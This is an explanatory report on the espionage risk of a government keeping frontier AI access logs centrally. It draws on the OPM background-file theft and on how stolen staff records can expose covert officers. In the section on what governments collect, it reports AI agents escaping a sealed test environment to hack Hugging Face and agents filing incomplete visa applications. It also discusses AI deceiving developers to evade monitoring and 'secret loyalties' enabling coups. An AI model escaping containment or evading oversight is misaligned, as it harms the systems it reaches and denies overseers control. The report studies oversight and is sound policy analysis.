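# Breaches of Government-Held Records and the Espionage Risk of Storing AI Access Logs Centrally

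## Access logs for frontier AI models and who might keep them

An access log for a frontier AI model records who used the model with more than ordinary permissions, when, in which version, with whose approval and for what stated purpose. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Researchers have proposed that developers keep such logs and show them to outsiders, so that a few people inside a company or a government cannot secretly use a very capable system. If one government agency held every developer's logs, a foreign intelligence service might want to steal them. Governments have lost sensitive records before. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed the theft of its files on people who had applied for security clearances.

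### Privileged access and what a log of it records

Most people use frontier models as customers. They send text through an app or a programming interface to a version that has had safety training and often runs behind filters. Privileged access is anything beyond that, such as access to the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone who has them can use to run a copy), to unreleased models, or to versions with safeguards removed.

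*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organization Apollo Research on how AI companies use their own systems, defines the phrase more narrowly as a group's ability and permission to use a system before its external release. The group may be the whole company, a few teams, the leadership or, in the extreme case, only the chief executive. The primer's examples also include government partners and outside testers, so privileged access can extend beyond the company's staff. Other AI systems may be users too, so the user named in a log entry will sometimes be a software agent. The primer also describes the helpful-only model, a common kind of unsafeguarded version that complies with every request, including harmful ones. Developers experiment with such models in research and withhold them from the public.

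Here is an invented entry of the kind that an access log might contain.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | J. Marsden, staff no. 4471 |
| Role | Research engineer, cyber evaluations |
| Time | 14 May 2026, 21:07 to 23:52 UTC |
| Model version | K-7, internal, unreleased |
| Safeguards | Off (helpful-only version, cyber filter disabled) |
| Approver | R. Halloran, head of evaluations |
| Stated purpose | Test whether K-7 can find unknown flaws in pump-control software |
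| Prompts or summary | Summary only: 212 prompts, two possible flaws, output in restricted storage |

Every field but the last is metadata, or data about an event without its content. The last can hold every prompt and reply or just a few lines of summary. A reviewer with full transcripts can compare the stated purpose with what Marsden asked the model to do, while a reviewer with only a summary has to trust whoever wrote it.

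### Why researchers want usage records

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the fullest argument for such records. It concerns AI far more capable than any that existed when it was written. Coups have always needed many people's help, so soldiers, officials or engineers can stop one by refusing to take part. AI systems that surpassed human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking could do much of the work these people do. A few executives or officials with exclusive access to such systems might then need nobody else's cooperation, and fewer people would be in a position to object or tell the press. Part of the remedy is to let other people see what the systems are doing and for whom.

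Forethought wants companies to log internal use of their AI systems and review it for attempts to get round security or build in a "secret loyalty", a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Live monitoring may miss such attempts because a single session can look innocent. Lobbying is legal, and people search for software flaws both to repair them and to exploit them. A pattern may show only over many sessions, and only to a reviewer who knows the user's role and duties. For versions without safeguards, Davidson and his co-authors suggest allowing access only through an interface that logs use, or requiring several people to consent. For AI research, where a ban on doubtful activities would block much honest work, they tentatively suggest allowing the activity, logging it, and later checking it against the person's official duties. They concede that many of their security measures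 could slow research or create legal risk.

Forethought asks developers to tell trusted outsiders who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much computing power, at least in high-stakes settings such as the military and AI research itself. The public would get a redacted version. Forethought also says that a developer that keeps a powerful strategic capability to itself should save logs and transcripts and share them with several trusted actors, who could include company staff, executive branch officials, legislators from all major parties, government AI safety institutes and independent auditors. A single government archive would fit this proposal badly, because heads of state are among the people who might attempt an AI-enabled coup, and one whose own officials alone held the logs could conceal that use of AI.

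Besides coups, Stix and colleagues worry mainly about an AI system that pursues its own aims and hides them from its developer. Logs play a smaller part in their proposals. They list audit logging among ordinary technical controls, alongside rate limits and expiring access tokens. An oversight board at each company could review internal usage daily and audit permissions, using dashboards and system logs that show whether users followed the rules. Rigorous "bookkeeping" would let independent experts, or even resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants, review the records later. In April 2025, they wrote that AI companies appeared not to be monitoring internal use at all, but they cited only one source for this, and it may now be out of date.

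The board might consist of independent experts or, once national security is at stake, officials from selected government agencies. Those officials could then read usage records inside the company. Stix and colleagues propose that a company send an agency a more limited set of information: test results, descriptions of each system's capabilities, usage policies, and plans for oversight and emergencies. This list leaves out usage logs, which an agency would need to find out who had used a model, because a usage policy only covers who may use it.

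### The choice of custodian

The custodian stores the access logs and decides who may read them. By default this is the developer, since its own servers produce the entries. A developer with something to hide can delete the logs or refuse to hand them over. Forethought considers insiders, especially senior executives, the most significant threat to a developer's internal security, because they may have or demand permissions that would let them access models without safeguards. The same permissions might give them access to the logs.

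Logs can also be lost through neglect. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue discusses incidents in which employees used AI tools without approval. Her team asks for logs, and on many occasions the client has replied three days later that it cannot find them, or that it never stored them although it thought it had. Systems overwrite old entries on a schedule, so the evidence begins to disappear at once. Her remarks concern companies in general, and a frontier developer should do better, but it would be unwise to assume that a log exists because someone meant to keep one.

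Keeping access logs with an outside custodian, such as an auditor or a government agency, prevents the developer from losing or destroying the evidence. It also gives intruders a second target, since the developer will normally keep its own copy. Under central custody, one body holds readable logs from several developers, so a single successful intrusion could expose them all.

The need for an outside custodian depends on whether the log's integrity or its confidentiality is at stake. Integrity means that nobody can change the record undetected, and confidentiality means that nobody can read it without permission. A tamper-evident log protects integrity by letting a reader detect later changes or deletions. If Halloran came to regret approving the session in May and had another name put in the entry, a reader could detect the change. But the log would not protect against a spy who copied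 the entry without altering it, and it would not catch a session that nobody logged or a purpose that Marsden misstated at the time.

Depositing a full copy of the access logs with an agency helps protect their integrity, because an investigator can compare the two copies, but it is a crude method that sacrifices confidentiality. Other methods sacrifice less. For model weights, Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of the model straight after training and saving the fingerprint in several safe places, so that people can later confirm that nobody has tampered with the file. Similar cryptographic methods exist for logs, so a good argument for having an outside body check access logs does not by itself justify having one store them.

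### What governments collect as of December 2026

Governments already receive some information about frontier models, much of it after something has gone wrong. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers to report certain safety incidents to state authorities. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a Mondaq article of April 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the laws' common elements. The largest developers, those with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue and models that take a great deal of computing power to train, must also publish their safety standards, according to LaRoche's *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (2026).

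The incident reports cover few kinds of event and require little detail. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that the three laws share one definition of a reportable incident, with four categories. Three of these require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer that must report an incident has to supply little more than the date and a brief summary. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, likewise finds that California has yet to secure sufficient information on serious incidents.

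A breach in July 2026 may have fallen outside the definition. Agents built on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report this. It is debatable whether the agents deceived anyone, and the link to catastrophe is hard to establish because financial damage was limited and nobody was injured. OpenAI's researchers had switched off the filters that block high-risk cyber activity in the company's public products, so the test involved privileged access. An access log with the fields above would have recorded who approved that access, for which models and for what purpose. It would not have answered Arnold and Llerena's other questions, such as how hard the test environment was to escape.

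LaRoche observes that the state laws do not specify what investigation must follow an incident report or what evidence the developer must keep. A developer could report an incident on time and then let the relevant access logs expire on their usual schedule, unless another duty prevented it, such as the duty to preserve evidence for expected litigation. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, with the first due in 2028. Auditors may well ask to see logs, but the audit does not put them in a state archive.

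States also collect assessments of how companies use their models internally, which are closer in subject to an access log. Some of the laws restrict what states may do with these assessments, and Arnold and Llerena object that the information is of little use if it stays in a state agency while the federal government leads on national security. They also want more sharing with allies, and note that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows European authorities to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. Their case is reasonable for incident reports, but if records as detailed as access logs were shared this way, each new recipient would give intruders another place to steal them from.

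Federal rules are still taking shape. On 4 October 2026 President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to recommend how to oversee frontier AI. According to MeriTalk (2026), a government technology news outlet, Clayton made incident reporting a central priority, and the force was considering whether to make reports mandatory. He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. On the public record, then, company reports to the force are voluntary.

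The administration also has a framework for AI models, which it had not published by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) lists unknowns including which models the framework covers and who may see it. Congress had not filled the gap. In mid-November, Thallam (2026) was still suggesting in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that Congress could create an incident-reporting regime. Ten days later, Rubenstein (2026) wrote in *The Myth of Inevitability* about what states should do unless Congress acts. One bill, the FRONTIER Act, would open a confidential federal channel for incident reports and override the three state laws, according to the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026).

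The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can obtain company records in a different way, by demanding them in an investigation. Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide probe of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Such demands could include access logs. The agency would then hold copies of the records it had requested for that case, rather than a standing collection.

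No known law requires developers to deposit their access logs with a government. The evidence is legal commentary, mostly on the American states, and there is less of it for the EU. But LaRoche writes specifically about the duty to keep evidence and reports no such duty in the three state laws, and a duty to hand over entire logs would be hard to overlook. The unpublished federal framework could contain such a requirement. Because there is no known central archive of access logs, and no known theft from one, any estimate of the risk has to start from other sensitive records that governments have held and lost.

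## How background-investigation files were stolen from the US Office of Personnel Management

### What the agency held

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the US federal government's human-resources agency. In the early 2010s it also ran most of the government's background investigations, the inquiries into a person's life that precede a security clearance or a sensitive federal post. The Defense Department, whose troops, civilians and contractors hold most clearances, handed its investigations to OPM in 2005. Centralizing the work meant that agencies did not each need their own investigators, and a person's next employer could reuse an existing file. Krebs on Security (2016), a news site on computer crime, notes that the CIA, however, vetted its own recruits.

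An applicant for a national-security position fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a 127-page questionnaire about relatives, roommates, foreign contacts, homes, jobs, debts, arrests, drug use and mental health. Investigators then interview people who know the applicant and add their findings to the file. According to Route Fifty's *OPM* (2015), OPM announced that the intruders had accessed these interview findings, along with usernames and passwords that applicants had used. A finished file describes many people besides the applicant, and a foreign intelligence service could use it to decide whom to recruit, blackmail or expose.

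Private companies did much of the fieldwork. One of them, KeyPoint Government Solutions, had employees with accounts on OPM's own systems.

### One intruder expelled, another missed

The fullest public account of the theft is *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a 241-page report written by the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority staff after a year's investigation. The committee's shorter *Timeline of Key Events* puts the first known access to OPM's network in July 2012. That date comes from malware that investigators found in 2015, and nobody has established how the intruders got in. The Register (2016) reports that US-CERT, the federal computer emergency team, warned OPM in 2012 about malware called Hikit on its servers. If so, OPM was warned almost two years before the first warning in the committee's timeline.

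Little is known about the following months, because OPM kept too few logs of its network traffic. The next known activity began in November 2013 and led to the theft of technical documents about OPM's systems. The first sign of the operation that took the background files dates from that December, but OPM did not recognize it until April 2015.

On 20 March 2014 US-CERT told OPM that data were leaving its network. Accounts differ on who noticed this, but neither credits OPM's own staff. The committee credits an unnamed third party. *Missed opportunities detailed ahead of personnel agency hack* (Tucker, 2016) credits Einstein, the government's intrusion-detection system, and describes a Homeland Security team that saw suspicious streams of data leaving between 10 p.m. and 10 a.m.

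OPM then watched the intruder for two months, with help from the FBI and the National Security Agency, to learn what the intruder wanted. During that time, according to the House Oversight Committee, the intruder copied documents about the systems that held the background files. A witness who had worked on the response to the breach told the committee that such documents might contain account names, machine names and network addresses, and would make an attacker more familiar with how the systems fitted together.

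Late in May the intruder installed software that records keystrokes on the workstations of several database administrators. With the administrators' passwords, the intruder could have reached the background files. On 27 May, OPM and Homeland Security went ahead with an expulsion they called the Big Bang. They reset administrative accounts, replaced the user accounts that the intruder had compromised, and took infected systems offline. The next day the response team concluded that the intruder was gone.

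They were right about that intruder, whom the committee's staff call Hacker X1. But on 7 May, while OPM was watching X1, another intruder, Hacker X2, had logged in with a KeyPoint employee's credentials, installed malware and created a backdoor. The Big Bang dealt with the accounts and machines that OPM knew X1 had accessed, and X2 was using others. X2 may have been on the network even earlier. Dark Reading (2016) quotes Jason Chaffetz, the committee's Republican chairman, as saying that two attackers had established themselves there by the beginning of 2014, which would fit the trace from December 2013.

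### The contractor's credentials

X2 came in through OPM's virtual private network, the encrypted connection that lets people work remotely, and looked like a contractor at work. This step lacked two-factor login, which asks for something the user holds, such as a smart card, as well as a password. Federal agencies were supposed to require it. At OPM, 99 percent of users needed only a password, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016).

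How X2 obtained the credentials is uncertain. Katherine Archuleta, OPM's director, testified that the adversary had entered with a compromised KeyPoint credential. Nextgov's *OPM contractors in the crosshairs* (2015) reports that KeyPoint's chief executive, Eric Hess, confirmed this but could not explain how the credential was compromised. Hess denied that his company was to blame. At a hearing on 24 June 2015, transcribed in the House Oversight Committee's *OPM Data Breach* (2015), he said that the employee had been working on an OPM system rather than a KeyPoint one. US-CERT had discovered an intrusion at KeyPoint in September 2014, but Hess said that the malware there had not worked properly and that he had seen no connection between the two cases.

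OPM introduced two-factor login for remote users early in 2015. The committee's staff concluded that the measure would have kept the intruder from continuing to get in, and Ann Barron-DiCamillo, then the director of US-CERT, testified that it had done so. But the intruder still took the fingerprints around 26 March 2015. Perhaps the new login did not yet cover every route in, or malware already inside kept working. A second factor stops someone from logging in with just a stolen password but does not remove a backdoor already installed, so it would have helped most before 7 May 2014.

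### From one account to the whole archive

In June 2014 X2 opened a remote desktop session, which lets a user operate a computer from another location, and reached servers that supported background investigations. Dark Reading reports that malware called PlugX was on one of OPM's main database servers and that the intruders reached the mainframe holding the investigation files on 23 June. They copied the files in July and August. On 29 July they registered the domain opmlearning.org, a name that would look harmless in a list of connections, and used it to control their malware.

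Network segmentation might have stopped this. It divides a network into zones and controls access between them, so that an account or machine in one zone gives no access to the rest. X2 started with a contractor's login, collected more powerful credentials, and reached the mainframe in about seven weeks. In December 2014 the intruders moved on to a Department of the Interior data center that stored OPM's personnel records, and took those as well. The majority's main technical recommendation was a "zero trust" network, which checks every user and connection, including those already inside.

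At the June hearing, Chaffetz suggested a simpler measure, saying that OPM should have walled off closed files. He asked why the SF-86 data of people not under investigation had been on the network at all. OPM thought the theft had probably reached anyone investigated since 2000, and Chaffetz later said it went back to people who had applied for federal jobs in the mid-1980s, including some who were never hired. Investigators sometimes need an old file, and fetching it from offline storage would have taken them longer. But few of the 21.5 million people in the stolen files can have been under investigation that summer, so OPM could have avoided most of the loss even if it had failed to keep X2 out.

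While X2 was copying the files, OPM was playing down X1's earlier breach. In July 2014, after press reports, it acknowledged that an intruder had taken material that spring but said the material included no personally identifiable information. This was not quite right even for X1's theft, because the documents contained some contractors' names and the last four digits of their Social Security numbers.

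### Discovery

OPM discovered the intruders in April 2015, when Brendan Saulsbury, an engineer who worked there for the contractor SRA, saw malware on the network sending signals to an outside server. Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, reconstructed the discovery in a House Oversight Committee (2016) letter based on interviews and US-CERT's reports. OPM's staff had noticed an unfamiliar security certificate in traffic to the domain opmsecurity.org, which was registered under the name Steve Rogers, Captain America's alter ego. The malware was disguised as part of McAfee antivirus software, which OPM did not use. Saulsbury told the committee that this made him certain it was malicious.

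OPM brought in the security company Cylance, whose tool eventually ran on 13,000 of the agency's machines. Cylance's president, Stuart McClure, said the tool found more than 2,000 pieces of malware. US-CERT turned OPM's findings into new search patterns for Einstein, which revealed the intrusion at the Interior data center. Another company, CyTech, claimed to have discovered the breach during a product demonstration on 21 April, but Cummings's letter shows OPM had found the same malware five or six days earlier.

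X2 entered OPM's network on 7 May 2014 and was discovered about eleven months later, a period known as its dwell time. By then, intruders had been in the network for 33 months, counting from the first known access in July 2012. OPM publicly disclosed the theft of the personnel records on 4 June 2015 and the theft of the background files on 9 July.

### How many people the thefts affected

| Material | When it left the network | People |
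|---|---|---|
| Background-investigation files | July and August 2014 | 21.5 million: 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million others, mostly spouses and live-in partners |
| Personnel records | December 2014 | 4.2 million current and former federal employees |
| Fingerprints | Around 26 March 2015 | 5.6 million, all of them among the 21.5 million |

These figures overlap because about 3.6 million people had data in both the background files and the personnel records, according to Defense One's *Second OPM Hack Stole Data of 21.5M People, Including Biometric* (2015). Counting those people only once gives a total of 22.1 million, almost 7 percent of the US population. OPM first estimated that 1.1 million people's fingerprints had been stolen and later raised the estimate to 5.6 million.

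OPM's total of 21.5 million probably understates how many people the files describe, because it includes only people whose Social Security numbers were in the stolen data. In June 2015, Archuleta said her staff were still deciding whether to count people whose other information was exposed but whose Social Security numbers were not. A neighbor or foreign friend named on an SF-86 could easily fall into that group.

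### Whether encryption would have helped

Critics faulted OPM for not encrypting the background files. Archuleta replied that encryption would not have prevented the theft, because the intruders had stolen privileged accounts and could have decrypted the data. Andy Ozment, a senior cybersecurity official at Homeland Security, made the same argument.

They were right about ordinary encryption. Encrypting a database's storage protects against someone who steals the disks or copies the raw files without the key. But the system has to decrypt records for authorized users, so an intruder who logs in with an administrator's credentials can read them.

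But this argument does not cover every way of using encryption. An investigator at KeyPoint needed only the files of the people he was investigating, not the other 21 million or so. If OPM had encrypted each file under its own key and released the key only to staff assigned to the case, an investigator's login would have opened only that investigator's cases. To read the rest, X2 would have had to capture the accounts that controlled the keys. X2 did gain higher privileges, so this defense might have failed too, but the extra steps would have taken time and given OPM more chances to notice. Archuleta said that OPM was looking into tools to hide data that even privileged users did not need to see.

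Limits on how much data each account could read would have complemented such a scheme. No investigator needs to read millions of files in a summer. A system that capped the number of files per account, or raised an alarm when a large transfer began, could have interrupted the theft even without encryption. OPM later installed software that automatically stops Social Security numbers and similar data from leaving the network without authorization.

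Chaffetz said that OPM's older systems could not support encryption. Some ran on COBOL, a programming language already in commercial use in 1963. But OPM's inspector general, Patrick McFarland, rejected the broader excuse that the old technology could not be properly secured. He agreed that OPM needed new systems, but told the hearing that it could take many steps to protect the existing ones in the meantime and had already taken some.

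### The inspector general's warnings

The inspector general's office had warned since at least 2005 that OPM's systems were vulnerable. Its 2014 audit found 11 of 47 major systems running without a valid authorization, the formal sign-off that someone has assessed a system's security and accepted the remaining risk. Tom's Hardware's *House Oversight Committee Blames Former OPM Leadership* reports that the office called the rising number of such systems "alarming". McFarland recommended that Archuleta consider shutting down the 11 systems. She answered that retirees would then go unpaid and the government could issue no new clearances. By June 2015, she said, ten of the 11 had received an extension or a limited authorization, which did not by itself make the systems safer.

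OPM also lacked a full inventory of its systems, McFarland testified in June 2015, though it planned to move all of them to a new network within two years. Without an inventory, the agency could hardly be sure that it had logged, patched or isolated everything that mattered. An intruder with the stolen technical documents may have known parts of the network better than some of its managers did.

OPM also spent little on cybersecurity, at $7 million in each of the fiscal years 2013 to 2015. Chaffetz called this the lowest figure among most agencies. According to spending tables in the House Oversight Committee's report, OPM spent the least of the 24 agencies listed for 2015, but the Small Business Administration, which did not hold the government's clearance files, spent less in 2013 and 2014.

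Some evidence supported OPM's defenders. Barron-DiCamillo testified that OPM's networks had been in much the same condition as those of similar agencies in May 2014, and that OPM had made a concerted effort to follow US-CERT's advice from that summer on. Archuleta, who took office in late 2013, pointed out that the inspector general's 2014 report had credited OPM with progress in managing security. So OPM's failings were common ones, and they did exceptional damage because of the files it held.

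### What the missing logs cost

OPM did not start logging traffic in and out of the system that held the background files until March 2014, after it learned that someone had stolen documents about the system. A committee staff member told Nextgov that the country would probably never know what data the intruders had touched for about 17 months after July 2012. The next traces of them date from late 2013. The majority report also states that the government will never know with certainty everything the attackers took.

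The 21.5 million figure therefore covers only the known loss. The intruders may have taken other things in 2012 and 2013, but no later investigation can determine whether they did, because the evidence never existed. This makes the damage harder to limit. Because OPM did not know exactly which files had been taken, the agencies concerned could not concentrate only on the people in those files and had to allow for the possibility that the intruders had seen others.

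KeyPoint's case shows how missing logs can also make a breach look smaller than it was. Hess told the committee that neither his company nor US-CERT had found evidence of personal data leaving KeyPoint's systems. Cummings said at the same hearing that KeyPoint had apparently lacked the logging needed to measure what was stolen. If he was right, investigators might have found no evidence of theft even if data had been taken. OPM announced that it would notify more than 48,000 federal workers that their information might have been exposed.

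A source in the US intelligence community asked Krebs on Security whether intruders who could steal so much unnoticed might also have altered the files to grant clearances to people they had recruited in advance. Krebs had heard no good answer by September 2016. There is no public evidence that this happened, but to rule it out, OPM would have needed reliable records of who had altered which file, or copies for comparison that the intruders could not reach.

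Some evidence also disappeared after the discovery. In August 2015 OPM returned the device that CyTech had used in its April demonstration, after wiping it. The committee's staff complained that OPM had failed to preserve all the relevant records. OPM could not show them a sample of the device's data until April 2016, and had to get that sample from US-CERT. Whatever its motive, OPM controlled evidence about its own failure while it was under investigation.

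### Who was responsible

American officials and most outside experts blame the Chinese government, but the majority report does not go that far. According to Federal News Network, the report's staff judged that the group Axiom was probably behind the breach discovered in March 2014, and the group Deep Panda behind those discovered in April 2015. They based this on the malware and on methods that resembled earlier hacks publicly linked to the same groups. They also thought the two attackers were probably connected and possibly coordinated, since they had the same target and similar techniques and timing. Security companies had already tied both groups to China, but Chaffetz said the report tried to establish only that the attackers came from overseas, not exactly who they were.

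PlugX, the backdoor software found at OPM, had appeared earlier in attacks on Tibetan and Hong Kong activists, which suggests Chinese involvement but doesn't identify an agency. This evidence is circumstantial, and groups can share or copy malware. Many observers suspect the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, publicly described the theft as Chinese work and said the United States would not have hesitated to do the same. His office may well have had evidence it could not publish. China denied responsibility.

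In 2017 the FBI arrested Yu Pingan, a Chinese national, on charges of supplying Sakula, malware that investigators linked to the OPM breach and other intrusions. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit computer hacking, and in February 2019 a court sentenced him to time served. His plea did not establish who had ordered the theft at OPM. The attribution to China is probably right, but the public case for it relies more on officials' confidence and similarities to other operations than on direct proof.

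### The dispute over blame

The House Oversight Committee's Democrats refused to endorse the majority report, objecting in *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016) that it neglected the role of contractors. The adversary had run a planned campaign against OPM and private companies, stolen federal workers' data from both, and entered OPM with a contractor's credentials. The Democrats thought the investigation's most significant finding was that the government required too little security from its contractors.

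Besides KeyPoint, hackers had broken into USIS, which did background checks for Homeland Security. Krebs on Security (2015) reports that they exploited a flaw in business software from SAP, and that USIS offered credit monitoring to 27,000 of the department's employees. Cummings complained that USIS took seven months to tell him that the breach had also affected immigration agencies, the intelligence community and the Capitol Police. Better security at OPM would not have protected the records that its contractors also kept.

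The Democrats also defended Donna Seymour, OPM's chief information officer, whose resignation Chaffetz had demanded at least five times. They pointed out that OPM found the breach in April 2015 with tools she had deployed. That is a fair point, but it does not explain why OPM adopted the tools so late, a delay the majority criticized. The argument about contractors is also incomplete. KeyPoint's credential may have been the weak point, but OPM decided that a password alone was enough to enter its network, and it left the archive within reach of someone who got in.

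### What changed afterwards

Archuleta resigned on 10 July 2015, the day after OPM announced the larger theft. Seymour left in February 2016, two days before she was due to testify to the House Oversight Committee. Under a new acting director, Beth Cobert, OPM reported that it had extended two-factor login to all users, begun continuous monitoring of its systems, restricted remote access to government-owned computers and put its security staff under one chief. The committee welcomed the changes but noted that OPM was still paying tens of millions of dollars to run its old and new systems side by side.

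Progress then slowed. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that OPM had yet to carry out 29 of its 80 recommendations. In some cases OPM had still not reset passwords from before the breach, and administrators continued to share accounts, which makes it hard to tell from a log who did what.

The government bought identity-theft protection for the people in the files, and Congress extended it from three years to ten. A class action settled for $63 million, with each successful claimant to receive between $700 and $10,000. These remedies suit a theft by criminals who want to open bank accounts in other people's names. They do little for people whose debts, relatives and foreign friends are now known to an intelligence service, or whose stolen fingerprints cannot be changed.

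The government also took the investigations away from OPM, in two stages. In 2016 it set up a National Background Investigations Bureau and made the Defense Department responsible for the bureau's computer systems. In 2019 it moved the bureau itself to the Defense Department, which had given up its own investigations in 2005. The department had far more money and expertise for defending a network, with a cybersecurity budget of $9.1 billion in 2015 compared with OPM's $7 million. But a single agency still held most agencies' files, and investigators kept using OPM's old computer systems because the department's replacement ran years behind schedule.

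## How stolen staff records expose intelligence officers

A foreign intelligence service can use stolen staff records to identify officers working under cover, find people it might pressure or recruit, and map who works on what. The OPM files were best suited to the first two uses. They covered so many federal employees that a missing file could be a clue that someone worked under cover, and they described the debts, illnesses and foreign relatives that a recruiter would want to know about. Mapping requires only a list of names and job assignments, which hackers claimed to have taken from the FBI in September 2026.

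### Identification by absence

Many intelligence officers abroad work in an embassy and pose as diplomats. The theft of OPM's records put CIA officers in Beijing at risk even though OPM held no files on most of them. US officials explained in the South China Morning Post's *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after massive cybertheft* that the Chinese could have compared OPM's files on State Department employees with a list of the embassy's staff, and that anyone on the list without a file might work for the CIA.

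A hypothetical example shows how much this comparison could reveal. An embassy has 120 staff, of whom 10 are intelligence officers under cover and 110 are real diplomats. Ninety percent of the covered officers have no file in the stolen records, and the rest have one from an earlier government job. Five percent of the real diplomats also have no file, perhaps because a clerk misplaced it or because their investigation began after the theft.

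| | No file | File | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered officers | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Real diplomats | 5.5 | 104.5 | 110 |
| All staff | 14.5 | 105.5 | 120 |

Before the comparison, any given employee has a 10 in 120 chance, or about 8 percent, of being a covered officer. On average, 14.5 employees have no file and 9 of them are covered officers, so the chance for an employee without a file rises to 62 percent. For an employee with a file, it falls to about 1 percent. Calculating with odds gives the same result, because a covered officer is 18 times as likely as a diplomat to lack a file (90 percent against 5), so a missing file multiplies the starting odds of 10 to 110 by 18.

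A 62 percent chance that a flagged employee is an intelligence officer would be enough for a counterintelligence service to start surveillance, though not enough to convict anyone. Following one person around the clock takes a large team. The host country could now watch 14 or 15 employees instead of 120 and still cover nine of the ten officers. Those officers might lead it to the local citizens passing them secrets, who would be in far more danger than a diplomat with immunity.

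The method works only if the stolen register is nearly complete. If 20 percent of the real diplomats had no file, there would be 22 of them alongside the 9 officers, and the chance that a person without a file was an officer would be only 29 percent. The stolen OPM files must have become less complete as new diplomats joined the State Department, although China could have limited the comparison to staff old enough to have joined before the theft. The CIA could not have repaired the damage by adding convincing files to OPM's database, because the thieves already had their copy. The comparison needs only two lists that ought to match, so a foreign intelligence service could also try it on the staff of AI developers.

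Simply having a file can also expose someone. An American who applies for a Chinese visa as a private businessman will attract attention if the stolen records show that he once sought a security clearance. CNN (2015) reported concern that China could use the OPM data to identify future intelligence employees who tried to enter the country. The stolen fingerprints would make this easier, because they match a person under any name. CNN's sources also thought that staff of the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency were at risk. Both agencies belong to the Defense Department, so some of their staff may have had OPM files that named their employer.

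### People to pressure or recruit

A hostile service could use the background files to learn which officials need money, which have something to hide, and which have family within reach of its country's police. A recruiter could then decide how to approach an official before meeting them.

In 2020, Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* reported that some US officials had wondered whether the theft of the OPM files explained a rise in Chinese attempts to recruit Chinese American translators who worked for US intelligence agencies. The approaches came when the translators visited family in China. The files would have helped China find such people, but China also scrutinized visa applications and could have noticed some of these visitors without the files.

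The files also showed what American investigators did and did not look for in an applicant. A foreign service could use this to choose and prepare its own agents to apply for sensitive jobs. Douglas Wise, deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency from 2014 to 2016, told Foreign Policy that US agencies had changed their screening procedures to account for this. Some officials also feared that China had secretly altered entries in people's files so that it could use the changes as leverage later.

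### Linkage with other thefts

Linkage means matching records from separate datasets to learn what none of them shows alone. It is easiest when the datasets share an identifier. The records stolen from OPM, the health insurer Anthem and the credit bureau Equifax all contained Social Security numbers, so a thief with all three sets could match them with little guesswork.

The records stolen from Anthem could have brought an OPM file up to date. Hackers moved records on about 78.8 million people to China in January 2015, according to the indictment summarized in the Justice Department's *Member of Sophisticated China-Based Hacking Group Indicted for Series of Computer Intrusions*. The records included addresses, email addresses, employers and incomes. Prosecutors did not list diagnoses or treatment among the fields, although press accounts often call the records medical data. SecurityWeek noted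 that the indictment alleged no connection to the Chinese government, so it is also less certain than many accounts suggest that the hackers worked for the state.

In February 2020, prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese army with stealing the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of about 145 million Americans from Equifax in 2017. According to a New York Times passage in ComplexDiscovery's *Press Announcement from United States Department of Justice*, the stolen information could reveal which officials were under financial stress and therefore open to bribery. Finding those officials would require credit histories, though, and the fields that prosecutors specified mostly identify people. They would help a thief link other datasets, but they do not by themselves show who is in debt.

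Hotel records show where people went. Hackers spent four years in the reservation system of Marriott's Starwood chain before the company discovered them in 2018, and exposed the data of as many as 500 million guests. The data included passport numbers, journeys and traveling companions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. investigators point to China in the Marriott data hack* (2018). Such records could suggest that a supposed trade official is an intelligence officer if they show the person repeatedly checking into hotels far from any trade office on the same nights as a foreign general.

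A second clue of this kind would make the host more certain about each person it identified at the invented embassy. Suppose that 60 percent of the covered officers, but only 10 percent of the real diplomats, have travel records that fit their official jobs badly. Among the people without files, this would pick out 5.4 of the 9 officers and 0.55 of the 5.5 diplomats. Each person picked out would then have about a 91 percent chance of being a covered officer, though the host would miss more of the officers than it would with the first clue alone. This assumes that the two clues are independent within each group, so that a diplomat without a file is no more likely than other diplomats to have odd travel records.

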